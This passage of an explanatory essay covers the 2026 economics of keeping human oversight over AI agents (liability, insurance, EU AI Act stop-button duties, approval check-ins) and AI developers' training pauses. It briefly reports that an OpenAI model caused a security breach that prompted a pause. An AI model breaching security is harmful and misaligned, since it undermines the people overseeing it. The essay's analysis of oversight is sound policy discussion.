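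Liability is the closest real equivalent to L in the game. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about a refund, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply to products put on sale after 9 December 2026, count software as a product, so an injured person won't have to prove that the software's maker was careless. But the rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help a shop whose agent bought the wrong pans. Liability also works badly when an agent harms thousands of people slightly, when nobody can trace the harm through a chain of agents, or when the damage exceeds what the firm owns.

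Insurance could help with the last problem, because a firm pays its premium before anything goes wrong. Suppose an agent that never checks in has a 1% chance each year of causing a £300,000 loss, and one that checks in before signing contracts has a 0.2% chance. Before profit and overheads, an insurer would charge £3,000 a year to cover the first agent and £600 to cover the second. The firm would save money by keeping check-ins as long as they cost less than £2,400 a year. The insurer must know both probabilities to set these premiums. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call the methods for pricing agent failures and assigning responsibility "still nascent" in their report on managing agents, which accompanies the Singapore Consensus.

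The EU AI Act would bind every firm selling into Europe, but its duties fall mainly on the providers of AI systems, while the firms that use the systems gain speed by skipping checks. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can monitor them, override their output and halt them with a "stop" button or something similar. The firms that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them, follow the provider's instructions and suspend use when a risk appears, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige them to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has specified.

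Even that duty won't apply to many agents. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or is used in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice, so the rules normally wouldn't cover a shop's purchasing agent. Article 14 is also closer to a duty to accept correction than a duty to ask, since an agent with a stop button could comply without ever pausing for approval. For firms that the rules do cover, L could be large, because fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawmakers delayed the rules largely because the technical standards weren't ready. Gardhouse and colleagues add that effective oversight can be costly enough to undermine an agent's main attraction, which is that it works alone.

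Audit laws are weaker still. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require outside audits. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, less than a millionth of Anthropic's value of about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November. New York City does require bias audits for some hiring software, but researchers who checked 391 employers there for a 2024 study found that only 18 had posted one. One reason is that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The EU AI Act similarly lets most providers classify their own systems.

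The Singapore Consensus offers a way to drop check-ins without developers competing to lower safety standards. More than 100 contributors, including staff of rival developers in the United States and China, worked on it after a meeting in May 2026. Its companion report says that people can't approve every action of a long-running agent. It recommends that developers require human approval for risky or irreversible actions and relax the requirement as an agent proves reliable.

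The larger the possible loss, the more proof an owner needs before relaxing approval. If she sees 300 orders in a row without an error, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, she needs 30,000 flawless orders, which would take more than eight years at ten a day. A rival who relaxes approval after the first month will look no worse for a long time. The Consensus can't stop him, because it describes itself as a scientific agreement on research priorities and "not a policy document".

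Some of L comes from buyers. Bengio and colleagues describe doubts about agents' reliability and security as a barrier to adoption, so a developer can lose sales by seeming careless. Armies feel a similar pressure when their own weapons hit friendly troops, but the civilian rules add little to it. In his January memo, however, Hegseth ranked slow adoption as the greater danger.

### What AI developers did in 2026

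Pausing a model's training resembles a check-in, because work stops until people are satisfied that it can safely continue. Developers paused training several times in 2026, and those pauses are a partial test of whether a firm will accept a delay that its rivals avoid.

Many employees of AI companies wanted everyone to slow down together. By August, the blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, was discussing an open letter calling for preparations to slow work on the most capable models. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, pointed out that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. He compared the summer's lull to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. AI developers had slowed a little without any rule against overtaking. Siegler thought such a rule might come from a White House plan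 to vet new models, or from the industry standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

In September, the companies' leaders asked for limits too. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's appeal on 9 September. Three days later, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and called for slower gains in capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk welcomed the essay. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* then called for shared international standards and common ways of reporting incidents.

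President Trump refused to slow AI development. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* describes him as sceptical of the idea, and the Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers train on, also disagreed with Amodei and Altman about slowing down.

OpenAI paused its most capable models in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, according to Lotz. But one of OpenAI's decisions followed a security breach by its own model, and the other followed bad test results. In both cases the company was reacting to harm or the prospect of it, as we would expect if L is large. The decisions are weaker evidence that a company will accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of caution when nothing has gone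 wrong.

Anthropic's delay is a better test. In June, the company had promised to slow down only if every rival did the same. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, six weeks would use up half its lead.

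UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were due to follow. But smaller research projects continued, and they will make up for some of the lost time.

Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. Rivals who can't see whether a company is keeping its promise have little reason to match it, just as the two shops could cooperate over time only if each saw what the other did. Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did move something, because in a legal filing in October the company had already told investors about a delay, and a false statement there carries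 legal risk. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It kept releasing products in the meantime, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

The delay did not visibly hurt Anthropic's share price. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement and 16% over the day, but an index provider added the company that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares. Any damage from a longer delay might not appear until the second half of 2027. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down may help the developers financially, because each new model costs more than the last.

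Amodei made a larger claim about Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June. He wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Again, only the company can say what it lost. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that sets it back in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

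Amodei also thinks that a company can gain enough from being careful to make up for what it loses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies soon take more interest in those practices. In the two-shop game, a reward above 1 for keeping check-ins would work as well as a charge above 1 for dropping them. Thezvi objects that this works well only if the company stays near the front, which pushes its rivals to build faster as well as more carefully.

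Anthropic's new waiting period is the clearest sign of what it won't do alone. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer, including Anthropic, wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter voluntary wait to investors' demand for new models. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

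Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. His proposed law would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. States could pass stricter laws, and developers would remain liable for harm. A law would also avoid relying on private agreements to slow down, which courts might treat as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such coordination would be legal. Its 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people but doesn't say what governments should do to companies that break them.

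Critics suspect the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objects to letting the company that is winning the race set its speed. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the public is watching AI closely and mostly distrusts it. Amodei's proposal leaves the capability thresholds to a regulator, so nobody can yet say which smaller developers it would cover. An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that they are 6 to 12 months behind, and he wants to keep restricting their access to advanced chips.

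By early December, Anthropic's delay was still in effect and the law was still a proposal. The year's events suggest that a company near the front will give up weeks of its lead without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and perhaps months when it thinks a particular model is dangerous. They offer little evidence about what a company that is behind would do.

Anthropic's two essays on slowing down concern how fast developers build models, not how often agents ask people for approval. Between the two essays, Anthropic made automated checks the default in most of its Claude apps, so more users stopped approving actions by hand. By its own figures, that was a reasonable trade, since the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But Anthropic didn't make the change depend on whether its rivals held back, and competition gave it no reason to wait.
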